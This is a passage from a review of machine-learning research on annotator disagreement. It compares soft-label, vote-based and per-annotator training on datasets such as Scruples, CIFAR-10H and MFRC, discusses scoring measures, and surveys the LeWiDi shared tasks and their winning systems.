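Sparse labels also caused problems in an earlier study, *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters* (2024). According to Ren and colleagues, Alvarez Nogales and Araque trained separate moral-foundations classifiers on subsets of annotators and combined their outputs with a prompted language model. The predictions varied a lot between annotators because some had supplied so little data.

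### Predicting individual Reddit users

Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, the source of *Scruples*, is closer to the car story because users give their own verdicts. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, collected about 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 users who had each given more than five. They kept only verdicts that the post's writer was or was not in the wrong, and gave their models only the title of each post, not the full story.

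With so many users, two-label heads of the kind that Davani and colleagues used would add about 20 million parameters. Plepi and colleagues instead represented each user by the average embedding of that person's comments on other posts. They compared this with several alternatives, including a plain identity number, and divided the data in three ways:

| Test data | Accuracy, average of comments | Accuracy, always "not wrong" | Macro F1, average of comments | Macro F1, identity number |
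|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known users, known situations | 86.1% | 70% | 83.3 | 82.1 |
| New users | 86.0% | 70% | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| New situations | 66.5% | 71% | 56.2 | 55.0 |

In the first two rows, the model had trained on other people's verdicts about the same post, so it could learn which verdict was most common in the thread. The high scores there do not come mainly from knowing the users. An identity number carries no information about a user who was not in the training data, yet the F1 with identity numbers is only one point lower for new users than for known ones. Identity therefore seems to add very little when the model has already trained on verdicts about the same post.

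On new situations, accuracy is lower than it would be from always answering "not wrong". Part of this shortfall is deliberate. Plepi and colleagues used a loss designed to stop the more common verdict from dominating, which can lower accuracy while raising macro F1. But they did not train a model to predict verdicts from the titles alone, so we can't tell from the experiment whether information about the users improved the predictions.

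The missing baseline also affects Plepi and colleagues' most interesting finding. On new situations, F1 was 65.7 for conflicts within families, 62.1 for those between friends and other close contacts, and 59.2 for those between colleagues or strangers. They conclude that modelling individuals helps more when the people in conflict are closer. That would make sense if users have firm and differing views about family duty. It is equally possible that verdicts on family conflicts are easier to predict for every user.

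These users had given only about 16 verdicts each on average, compared with thousands from each MFTC annotator. The model's accuracy for a user correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with the number of that user's verdicts in training. Sixteen verdicts on unrelated quarrels may be too few for the model to learn, for example, that a user usually takes the family's side.

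## Experiments on tasks other than moral judgment

On *Scruples*, soft labels closed only 5% to 10% of the gap between a majority-vote model and the best attainable score. Whether that is a poor result depends on how much keeping the votes helps on other tasks. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, with 14 training methods, six datasets and six performance measures. Training on soft labels and repeated labelling, the two simplest ways of keeping the votes, did best. Repeated labelling treats every vote as a separate training example, which amounts to using the loss on vote counts.

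### Fourteen methods on six datasets

Only one of the six datasets, the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC), is about morality. Its annotators marked the moral sentiments in comments, so the task is closer to MFTC's than to judging the woman and her car. Kurniawan and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model of about 100 million parameters on each dataset, and the much larger Llama 3 on the five English ones.

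In their 2025 preprint they plot the margins over majority voting without tabulating them. They do list every setting (one model on one dataset, scored by one measure) in which a method failed to beat majority voting substantially. Counting the remaining settings gives the last two columns:

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Votes per text | Separate votes ahead | Soft labels ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
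| HS-Brexit | Hate speech | 1,000 | 6 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| MD-Agreement | Offensiveness | 10,000 | 5 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ArMIS | Misogyny, in Arabic | 1,000 | 3 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| ChaosNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 3,000 | 100 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| MFRC | Moral sentiment | 18,000 | 3.4 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| TAG | Area of law | 11,000 | 5.5 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

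(ChaosNLI has 24 settings because its two halves count separately.) Each method was ahead in 68 of the 78 settings.

Training on label distributions helped in every setting on both MFRC and ChaosNLI. Because ChaosNLI doesn't involve anyone's values, the MFRC result is only weak evidence that distributions help more on moral data than on hate speech or misogyny. Counting the settings where they helped also doesn't show how large the gains were. MFRC's annotators could choose several labels per comment, so a majority vote presumably discards any sentiment that only one of three people noticed, which would put majority voting at a disadvantage whatever the subject.

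Soft labels or separate votes were among the best methods in 70 of the 78 settings, and seven of the eight exceptions were on MFRC. Keeping the votes helped on MFRC, but some more elaborate way of using them helped more. ArMIS has the weakest results, and Kurniawan and colleagues treat it as an outlier because it is very small and its scores vary more between runs.

Some methods that start from all the votes do worse than majority voting. One of them trains only on whichever of an item's labels the model already rates most probable. It consistently did worse than majority voting on ArMIS and both halves of ChaosNLI, probably because training can then skip any vote that differs from the model's initial prediction. The design from the previous section, with a separate head for each annotator, came fourth or fifth in the average ranking, depending on how the heads' predictions were combined.

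### Scoring by overlap

Kurniawan and colleagues also propose a new measure, soft micro F1. Ordinary F1 counts the items that both the model and the annotators put in a class. The soft version allows partial membership, so the car story, with six votes out of ten, belongs to "wrong" to a degree of 0.6. If $P_{ik}$ is the share of annotators who gave item $i$ the label $k$, and $Q_{ik}$ is the model's prediction of that share,

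$$\text{soft micro F1} = \frac{2\sum_i \sum_k \min(P_{ik}, Q_{ik})}{\sum_i \sum_k (P_{ik} + Q_{ik})}$$

The minimum measures how much the prediction and the vote overlap. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 on the car story, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. A model that is certain of "wrong" has an overlap of 0.6. When each annotator chooses exactly one label, the formula reduces to the average overlap, or 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, which Kurniawan and colleagues call soft accuracy.

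The new score is easier to interpret than scores based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cluster near their maximum. On MFRC, the small model trained on majority votes scored 0.954 on a Jensen-Shannon measure and 0.591 on soft micro F1.

With small panels, though, soft accuracy can reward overconfident forecasts. Suppose 80% of the public would condemn someone and three random people vote. All three condemn 51% of the time, so a forecast of 1.0 has a slightly higher expected overlap with the votes (0.800) than the correct forecast of 0.8 (0.795). With one vote per story, the highest-scoring forecast is always complete certainty in the more popular label. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same fault to a lesser degree, but cross-entropy doesn't have it.

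This may explain some of the odd results on MFRC, which has 3.4 votes per comment. Training directly on the measure used for scoring beat both simple methods in three of four comparisons there, but in none of the 22 comparisons elsewhere. However, ArMIS has even fewer votes per item and doesn't show this pattern.

To check their measures against people's preferences, Kurniawan and colleagues collected about 1,200 judgments from 18 practising lawyers. For each judgment, a lawyer saw a legal problem with two models' predictions of the relevant areas of law and chose the more accurate prediction. Among methods that used the small model, soft micro F1 correlated with the lawyers' preferences at 0.80 and ordinary micro F1 at 0.79. Among the Llama models the correlations were 0.34 and 0.00, and neither was statistically significant. With both language models, the lawyers preferred the predictions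 from training on soft labels to those from training on majority votes, but with Llama they ranked repeated labelling below majority voting.

### How large the gain is

Singh and colleagues, whose study also circulated as *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), report the size of the gain from soft labels. They kept a pretrained language or image model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, once with majority labels and once with soft labels.

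| Data | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, majority | KL divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| Sentence inference (ChaosNLI) | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

All three reductions in KL divergence are statistically significant. Of the differences in accuracy, only the gain on sentence inference is.

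Singh and colleagues say that the benefit grows with the number of annotators. Their entropy correlations partly support this. The correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, but only from 0.23 to 0.29 on politeness, which has about seven. However, KL divergence fell by a slightly larger percentage on politeness than on ChaosNLI.

The percentages are hard to compare because, as with the oracle on *Scruples*, even a perfect forecast of the public's views can't match a small panel exactly. With $N$ votes and $K$ labels, its expected KL divergence from the votes is roughly

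$$\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

This floor is 0.01 for ChaosNLI, which has three labels, and about 0.3 for the politeness data, which has five. No model could have got much below 0.3 on politeness, and soft labels removed 0.069 of the remaining 0.13 above the floor, or about half. The estimate is crude for such small panels, and the floor would be lower for texts on which most people agree. Still, a substantial gain can look small when a data set has few votes per item, as most moral data sets do.

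### Photographs with fifty votes each

Singh and colleagues took their photographs from CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Peterson's team paid 2,571 crowd workers to sort 10,000 tiny, blurry pictures into ten categories, such as cat, deer and truck, and collected 511,400 judgments, about 51 per picture.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on annotators' vote shares and, for comparison, on the pictures' original labels. They tested the networks on other pictures against a single correct label, so reproducing the votes would not in itself raise a network's score. Training on vote shares raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on pictures similar to the training set. On a test set chosen to be unlike the training pictures, where a zebra counts as a horse and an ibex as a deer, accuracy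 rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy improved much more, by 29% on the similar pictures and 38% on the others. The networks trained on vote shares were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Some of that improvement doesn't require votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared soft labels on CIFAR-10H with label smoothing and with mixup, a technique that blends two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion:

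| Training | Accuracy | KL divergence from votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.575 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.473 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.399 | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.356 | 0.39 |

Smoothing reduced KL divergence nearly half as much as soft labels did. Mixup reduced it 80% as much and had the best accuracy. But on entropy correlation, which measures how well a model identifies the pictures that divide people, both did worse than majority voting, and only soft labels did better. Some of the reduction in KL divergence is therefore possible without the distribution of votes, but learning where people disagree seems to require that distribution. For someone who wants to know which moral stories are divisive, entropy correlation, in the last column, matters most.

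### How many voters, and how reliable

To see how many votes are enough, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew between five and 50 votes per picture from the full set. With five votes, soft labels gave a cross-entropy of 0.586. A majority vote over all 51 or so gave 0.728, and soft labels from all of them gave 0.510. Five votes, kept separate, therefore provided about two thirds of the benefit of fifty. (The comparison is approximate, since the experiments used different numbers of training runs.)

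They also tried training the network on one vote per picture in each pass through the data, drawn at random from that picture's votes. If $p$ is the vote distribution and $q$ the prediction, the gradient with respect to the network's scores is $q - p$ on average, the same as for soft labels. Using single votes only adds random variation around that average, especially on pictures people disagree about. With five votes per picture, training on single votes reduced cross-entropy from 0.586 to 0.560. Single votes beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons across three methods and four panel sizes, although none of the differences is significant after correction for multiple tests. With the full distributions, the two approaches tied.

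Kurniawan and colleagues found a different pattern with Llama. On ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item, training on each vote separately did much better than training on soft labels. The two losses are equivalent when every item has the same number of votes, and longer training with soft labels didn't close the gap. They suggest that a large model benefits from being able to approach the distribution one vote at a time. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it is unclear why the number of votes per item would have opposite effects for photographs and sentences.

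Votes also have to be good. Uma and colleagues compared soft labels in 2020 not only with majority votes but also with expert labels, on three tasks where a correct answer exists:

| Task | Annotators' accuracy | Majority vote | Soft labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 68% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Photographs of places (LabelMe) | 69% | 80.4% | 84.9% | 97.2% |
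| CIFAR-10H | 95% | 65.7% | 66.6% | 65.2% |

The last three columns show the models' accuracy. Soft labels beat majority votes on every task, though only slightly on CIFAR-10H. But on tasks where annotators were wrong about a third of the time, training on expert labels beat soft labels by 9 and 12 percentage points. Soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes as well as their reasonable doubts. On CIFAR-10H, a crowd layer was more accurate than soft labels, at 68.3%, but had the worst cross-entropy of any method, 3.51 against 1.11.

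Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison in their survey *Learning from Disagreement*, retraining the main methods on each available dataset. Soft labels beat both aggregated and expert labels when an item had many judgments from good annotators. Otherwise, combining expert and soft labels usually gave the best accuracy. That combination isn't possible for the car story, because no expert can supply the correct verdict. Careless votes do the same damage on a moral question, however, and are harder to spot because they look just like dissenting ones.

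### Which items benefit

Collecting new votes can also correct wrong original labels, and any gain from those corrections will look like a gain from soft labels if a study compares soft labels with the original ones. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* separates the two effects. It uses images of handwritten digits and computer-generated ambiguous digits, with about six new annotations per image from a pool of 480 people. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit, so the labels include individual doubt as well as disagreement.

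The new majority label differed from the original on about a third of the ambiguous digits. Switching to the new majority label raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points on images where people agreed, but by 1 to 4 points where they didn't. Switching from the new majority label to soft labels added another 4 to 7 points on both kinds of image. On ordinary handwritten digits, the new majority labels hardly changed accuracy, and soft labels added 1 to 5 points.

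In the strongest of the three networks tested, soft labels reduced KL divergence from 0.905 to 0.479 on the ambiguous digits that people labeled differently, but only from 0.266 to 0.262 on those they labeled unanimously. A data set with more items that people disagree on should therefore show a larger average gain, even if the disagreements are no more meaningful.

### Legal passages, where majority votes won

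Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2024), in *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question*, found a case in which separate annotations did worse than majority votes. Members of the public had described their legal problems to an Australian charity. About five lawyers chose an area of law for each description and highlighted the passages that supported their choice. The majority version kept only the words that more than half of the lawyers had highlighted.

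A BERT model trained on majority passages scored an F1 of 18.2 for finding passages with exactly the right start and end, compared with 11.8 when it was trained on each lawyer's passages separately. The two versions did about equally well on individual words (53.0 and 52.8), so training on separate annotations mainly made the model worse at deciding where a passage begins and ends.

This is probably because the model has to return a single passage. If three lawyers mark the same sentence but start at different words, each start gets a third of the probability, so the model's choice among them is close to arbitrary. A majority vote avoids this because it picks the middle start before training. Returning a single passage also means that the model's score doesn't improve if it correctly predicts that the lawyers differed.

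The scoring also favoured majority votes, because Kurniawan and colleagues tuned both versions against majority passages. This doesn't fully explain the majority version's lead, which was still 23.3 to 19.9 when they scored each prediction against whichever lawyer it matched best. With DeBERTaV3, a stronger language model, its lead on exact passages shrank to 19.0 against 18.2, and the version trained on separate annotations was slightly ahead on words.

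The TAG dataset in the 2026 comparison comes from the same charity and also has lawyers as annotators. The task was to predict areas of law, and keeping the annotators' votes instead of only the majority label usually helped, so legal disagreement does not in itself stop the method from helping. A question with a handful of possible verdicts, like the one about the car, is much more like the TAG task than like the search for passages.

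### Scores that match the training target

Most of the large gains are on metrics that compare predictions with vote distributions. These metrics favour models trained on soft labels, because those models were trained to minimise cross-entropy against the votes. A majority-vote model that is certain of "wrong" on the car story scores badly on them, even though it gives the label it was trained to predict.

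The digit experiments show how strong this effect can be. The ambiguous digits had labels generated by another model. When scored against such generated labels on the images that divided people, networks trained on them reached 77% to 88% accuracy, while networks trained on human labels reached 48% to 59%. When scored against the human majority, the networks trained on generated labels fell to between 54% and 56%, below every network trained on human soft labels. High accuracy against the kind of label used in training is therefore not evidence that those labels were the right target.

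Defenders of soft labels reply that the vote distribution is the right target when people reasonably disagree. Plank argues that taking label variation seriously means evaluating models on more than accuracy. Singh and colleagues add that a model with 60% confidence on a question that splits annotators 60–40 is more useful than one with complete confidence. Scoring against majority labels also favours models trained on majority labels, and nobody calls that circular. Soft labels have also given equal or better accuracy, the measure opponents prefer, in nearly all the classification experiments above, and Peterson and colleagues' gains were measured against single correct labels.

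I find no good answer to this reply where the aim is to predict how people will judge, as it is with moral verdicts.

On CIFAR-10H, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's soft labels lowered cross-entropy by 30% compared with a majority-vote model without temperature scaling. This comparison does not show how much of the gain temperature scaling could also provide. On *Scruples*, where the majority-vote models did use temperature scaling, the reduction was only 1% to 3%. Panel sizes also differ between the two data sets, so the contrast may have nothing to do with morality.

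## The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

The gains on CIFAR-10H and *Scruples* are hard to compare because each research group chose its own data, models and metrics. A shared task removes some of those differences. The organisers publish training data, keep the test labels secret so that nobody can tune a method on them, and score every team's predictions the same way. The teams still differ in their language models, computing budgets, extra data and skill, so if a team that trained on soft labels beats one that trained on majority votes, the labels may not be the reason. Rankings mostly show what scores are attainable. Ablations, in which a team retests its own system with one part removed, are better evidence of what caused a gain.

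The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) series has had three editions. The first two, in 2021 and 2023, were part of SemEval, a long-running set of competitions on the meaning of language. The third was held in 2025 at NLPerspectives, a workshop for perspectivist research.

### 2021: five datasets and one entrant

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes five datasets, although the organisers of later editions count six. Only the humour data was subjective. Five crowd workers judged which text was funnier in each pair of short texts, mostly puns. The other four datasets have reference answers.

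More than 100 groups signed up, but only one, called UOR, submitted predictions for the final test. Two others said they couldn't come up with a new method. The baselines were also hard to beat, since the organisers had built a strong model for each dataset. On the four datasets with reference answers, they trained the same model once on majority votes and once on soft labels:

| Task | Labels per item | F1, majority | F1, soft | Cross-entropy, majority | Cross-entropy, soft | Cross-entropy of an even guess |
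|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 16.4 | 0.753 | 0.767 | 2.263 | 1.084 | 2.48 |
| Is a phrase's referent new to the text? | 11.9 | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.397 | 0.273 | 0.69 |
| Photographs of places (LabelMe) | 2.5 | 0.806 | 0.833 | 2.833 | 1.691 | 2.08 |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 51.1 | 0.646 | 0.698 | 2.610 | 1.052 | 2.30 |

Soft labels did better on every task by both measures. They lowered cross-entropy by 31% to 60%, far more than on *Scruples*. But the last column, which assumes natural logarithms, shows that on both sets of photographs the majority-vote model had a higher cross-entropy than an even guess would have. It classified most of the pictures correctly, so it must have been badly overconfident. Temperature scaling can flatten any prediction into an even guess, so even without soft labels it would have removed at least the part of the gap above the even-guess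 score.

On CIFAR-10H, the UOR team trained on majority votes and beat the organisers' soft-label model on both F1 (0.769) and cross-entropy (0.827). But the team also used a better image network and a training technique that helps networks generalise, so we can infer little about the labels from the ranking.

The organisers tested only one model of their own on humour, the one task where people's tastes mattered, so there is no comparison between majority votes and soft labels. The model's F1 was 0.557 and its cross-entropy was 0.728, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a 50/50 guess.

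### 2023: hate speech, misogyny and abuse

The second edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), included only subjective tasks and used cross-entropy as the main score. More than 130 groups registered, about 30 submitted predictions and 13 wrote papers.

| Dataset | Judgment | Items | Annotators per item | Unanimous items | Best cross-entropy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
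| HS-Brexit | Hate speech | 1,120 | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| ArMIS | Misogyny, in Arabic | 943 | 3 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse of chatbots | 4,050 | 3 or more | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| MD-Agreement | Offensiveness | 10,753 | 5 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

The baseline assigned the more common label to every item with complete certainty, so beating it proves little. On ArMIS, five teams scored worse than they would have by giving each label a probability of 50%.

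The edition provides little evidence about which methods work, because none of the seven best teams wrote a paper. From a short survey and partial descriptions, Leonardelli and colleagues found that the top two teams had trained on soft labels, but so had some of the weakest. Two teams used separate outputs for each annotator, following Davani and colleagues, and finished 20th and joint last. Few teams trained on majority votes. UMUTeam, which ignored disagreement in training, ranked six places lower by cross-entropy than by F1. This would be expected if soft labels mainly improve the predicted distribution, but it is only one team, and other features of its system could explain the drop.

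The organisers also pooled the predictions of 14 leading systems and grouped the items by how much annotators agreed. On the most divided items, the systems' single labels were wrong 46% of the time. This is close to the 50% error rate of random guessing between two labels, as expected when the majority vote of a small panel is itself partly random.

HS-Brexit contains the clearest sign in the series that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. Three of its six annotators were Muslim immigrants in the United Kingdom and three formed a control group. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely about a tweet, the immigrants had marked it as hateful and the control group had not. Random carelessness could not produce such a one-sided pattern. But six people are too few to show how the wider groups would judge, and the pattern doesn't show whether the annotators held different values or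 recognised different expressions as hostile.

### 2025: distributions and individuals

The third edition was smaller. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report 53 registrations, 15 teams and nine papers. The four datasets are very unequal in size:

| Dataset | Judgment | Items | Annotators per item | Annotators in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is a reply? (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 872 |
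| MultiPICo | Is a reply ironic? (nine languages) | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | 506 |
| Paraphrase | Do two questions mean the same? (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 500 | 4 | 4 |

Teams could enter two competitions. In Task A, as in earlier editions, systems predicted the label distribution of each item. In Task B, they predicted each named annotator's answer. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve walks in and says "hi", and the reply is also "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm at 1, 3, 1 and 2. For Task A, a system had to predict that half of them would choose 1, a quarter 2 and a quarter 3. For Task B, it had to predict which annotator would give which rating.

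A system could do well on Task A and badly on Task B if it predicted the right distribution of ratings but assigned them to the wrong annotators. Doing well on Task B and badly on Task A is harder, since correct predictions for every annotator add up to the correct distribution.

### Why the organisers dropped cross-entropy

The 2023 results already showed a problem with cross-entropy. It cannot fall below the entropy of the votes, so even perfect predictions score worse on a dataset with more disagreement. The best scores on ArMIS and MD-Agreement were both about 0.47. Judging by how often their annotators disagreed, the lowest possible scores were roughly 0.22 and 0.34, so the best predictions on ArMIS were almost twice as far from perfect as those on MD-Agreement. KL divergence solves this problem by subtracting the entropy.

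It doesn't solve the other problem, the unlimited penalty for overconfidence. Scoring programs have to cap that penalty, and a few overconfident answers can then decide a team's rank. In 2021, UOR entered the organisers' humour model, apparently unchanged. UOR's F1 was close to the organisers' (0.513 against 0.557), but its cross-entropy was five times as high (3.697 against 0.728), possibly because the team had submitted labels instead of probabilities.

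Leonardelli and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rizzi and colleagues, who found several such counterintuitive properties and preferred Manhattan distance for tasks with two labels. The organisers therefore used it for irony and inference.

Manhattan distance is also flawed on a rating scale, because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. For the exchange with Steve, the true distribution over the six ratings is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0). If one system predicts a rating of 2 instead of 3 for the last quarter of the votes, and another predicts 6, both have a Manhattan distance of 0.5, though the second prediction is plainly worse.

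Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If $F_P(n)$ is the share of votes at or below rating $n$, then

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_n |F_P(n) - F_Q(n)|$$

The running totals for the three distributions are:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
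| Prediction with 2 in place of 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Prediction with 6 in place of 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first prediction puts a quarter of the votes one step away from where they belong, and the second puts a quarter three steps away. The largest possible distance is 5 on this scale but 10 on the paraphrase scale, so scores still can't be compared across datasets.

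Replacing cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance had a drawback. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, whereas Manhattan distance can favour overconfident forecasts when few people vote on each item. Wasserstein distance has the same fault. With one vote per item, for example, the best forecast puts all its probability on the median rating. Most items in 2025 had only about four to six votes. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that models producing smoother, and arguably more plausible, distributions generally do poorly under this scoring. The winning team got its best development scores on two datasets by making its predicted distributions sharper. This may have worked because the measures favour sharper predictions, or because the team's original predictions were poorly calibrated.

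### Opt-ICL, the winning system

The winner, Opt-ICL, relies on in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, Sorensen and Choi (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 twice.

The first round used more than 40 datasets that involve human variation, chance or uncertainty. All were put into the same format, a task description followed by alternating inputs and outputs. The examples were shuffled, and the loss was computed only on the outputs, so the model practises inferring the next answer from earlier ones.

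The second round used the competition's own data. Each training sequence contained ratings from a single annotator, so the model was trained to adapt to one person at a time.

Sorensen and Choi predicted how an annotator would rate a new item by prompting a language model with that person's basic demographics, a random selection of their past ratings, and then the new item. The prompt could hold up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for about 16 past ratings for irony, 29 each for sarcasm and inference, and 35 for paraphrase. They used the model's probabilities for the possible answers as the distribution for that annotator.

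For Task B, they submitted the likeliest label on the two-option questions and the median on the rating scales, since the median minimises the expected absolute error. For Task A, they averaged the distributions of the people who had labelled the item. On sarcasm and inference, they then sharpened this average, as mentioned above, by blending it with the distribution of their single-answer predictions. The whole process is slow, taking 23 and a half hours on one high-end graphics processor for the irony test set alone.

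### DeMeVa, the runner-up

Ignatev and colleagues, the DeMeVa team, did no training for their main entry. They gave existing language models, including GPT-4o, ten of an annotator's past answers and asked them to predict that annotator's answer to a new item. They then counted the predicted answers for all the item's annotators to get the label distribution.

Their experiments mostly compared two ways of choosing the ten answers. One method picked items similar to the new one while avoiding near-duplicates. The other picked answers so that each label appeared about as often as in the annotator's full record. With GPT-4o, matching the record did better on the sarcasm distributions (0.792 against 0.840), while the two methods scored nearly the same on irony (0.469 and 0.466). Adding the annotators' written explanations to the record-matching prompts improved the paraphrase score from 1.25 to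 1.12.

The models could copy individual annotators' habits. One paraphrase annotator gave most unrelated questions a 0 where others gave negative scores, and the models learned to predict 0 for that annotator and avoid it for two others. But they often predicted a unanimous vote on items that only looked simple. For example, in one exchange somebody reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?", which most annotators found ironic.

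Ignatev and colleagues suspect that language models rely too much on common sense. The method may also be part of the problem, because counting each annotator's most likely answer can turn several slight preferences into a unanimous vote, as it can with separate heads. On irony, Opt-ICL avoids this by averaging the probabilities.

### Final rankings

Lower scores are better throughout. Teams whose scores did not differ significantly shared a rank, and each team's average rank across the four datasets determined its final standing.

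| Competition | Dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Sarcasm | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Distribution | Irony | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Distribution | Paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Distribution | Inference | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Distribution | *Average rank* | 1.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 7.25 |
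| Individuals | Sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Individuals | Irony | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Individuals | Paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Individuals | Inference | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
| Individuals | *Average rank* | 1.5 | 2 | 3.25 | 4.75 |

The third-placed team, twinhter, trained a much smaller BERT-based model on pairs of a text and an annotator. The team clearly won the individual competition on the two datasets with only four annotators, who had each labelled nearly 400 training items. Those test sets have only 50 items each, and all three teams tied for first on the paraphrase distributions.

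On the irony dataset, a baseline that always gave the more common answer was wrong for 31.6% of individual labels, and Opt-ICL, the best system, was wrong for 28.9%. No other team beat the baseline significantly. Even with 16 of a person's earlier answers in the prompt, Opt-ICL was only slightly better than the baseline at predicting who would find a reply ironic.

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of Opt-ICL to see what each contributed to the distributions:

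| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.20 | 0.449 |
| One past rating per annotator | 0.851 | 0.448 | 2.27 | 0.484 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.963 | 0.486 | 1.15 | 0.446 |
| No training on the 40 other datasets | 0.749 | 0.450 | 1.21 | 0.418 |
| No demographics | 0.751 | 0.430 | 1.17 | 0.458 |

They call the past ratings crucial, which is fair for the paraphrase dataset. On the two large datasets, though, removing the training on competition data hurt performance about twice as much as removing the past ratings. That training also teaches the model how people in general rate such texts. The test with only one past rating may exaggerate the value of the others, because the model had been trained with many.

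The extra datasets helped significantly only on irony, even though none of them contained irony data. Demographics had a small effect on irony and no significant effect elsewhere, in line with the findings of Orlikowski and colleagues. But the fourth-placed team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller RoBERTa model.

### Did predicting individuals first help?

All three leading teams predicted individual annotators' answers and then combined them into distributions. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding how annotators behave improves predictions overall. However, no team reported using the same language model and data to compare this method with predicting distributions directly, which weakens the evidence.

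Systems that predicted the distribution directly sometimes did just as well. On irony, the PromotionGo team trained a multilingual model directly on Manhattan distance and scored 0.428, not significantly different from Opt-ICL's 0.422. On inference, a team that estimated ambiguity from machine-written explanations tied with twinhter for first place.

Ignatev and colleagues tried both routes, with different models. They trained RoBERTa to match the sarcasm distributions, using Wasserstein distance as the loss. Averaging its predictions with those of a second version trained on a different loss gave a score of 0.797, against 0.792 for GPT-4o with ten past answers per annotator. On paraphrase the direct route was much worse, at 1.558 against 1.12, but RoBERTa had only 400 training items for an 11-point scale, and GPT-4o was also given the annotators' explanations.

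The competition also favoured systems that model individual annotators, because everyone who labelled a test item had also labelled training items, and the teams knew who was on each panel. A panel of four can easily differ from the wider public, and a system that models its members can predict part of that difference. It has no such advantage in predicting how strangers would judge the woman who refused to lend her car. LeWiDi has not tested predictions for new annotators.

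### No moral-judgment dataset so far

None of the three editions included a dataset of moral judgments, and LeWiDi's home page listed no fourth edition as of April 2026. The series therefore provides no direct evidence on whether training on annotators' label distributions helps more on moral questions.

A related series, EXIST, has run competitions on sexism in social networks since 2021, and its organisers scheduled the sixth for September 2026 at the CLEF conference in Jena. Its scope runs from open misogyny to implicit sexism. Calling a post sexist usually condemns it, so the subject is closer to morality than paraphrase is. But readers of the car story have to weigh one obligation against another, and a person can recognise sexism without doing that.

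Adding one moral dataset to LeWiDi would not show whether training on label distributions helps more on moral judgments, because results already vary widely between tasks. Opt-ICL's distance from the true distributions was 63% lower than the baseline's on paraphrase, 36% lower on sarcasm, 25% lower on inference and 19% lower on irony. A 40% reduction on moral verdicts would fall within that range. It could also result from the rating scale, the size of the panels or the number of labels per person.

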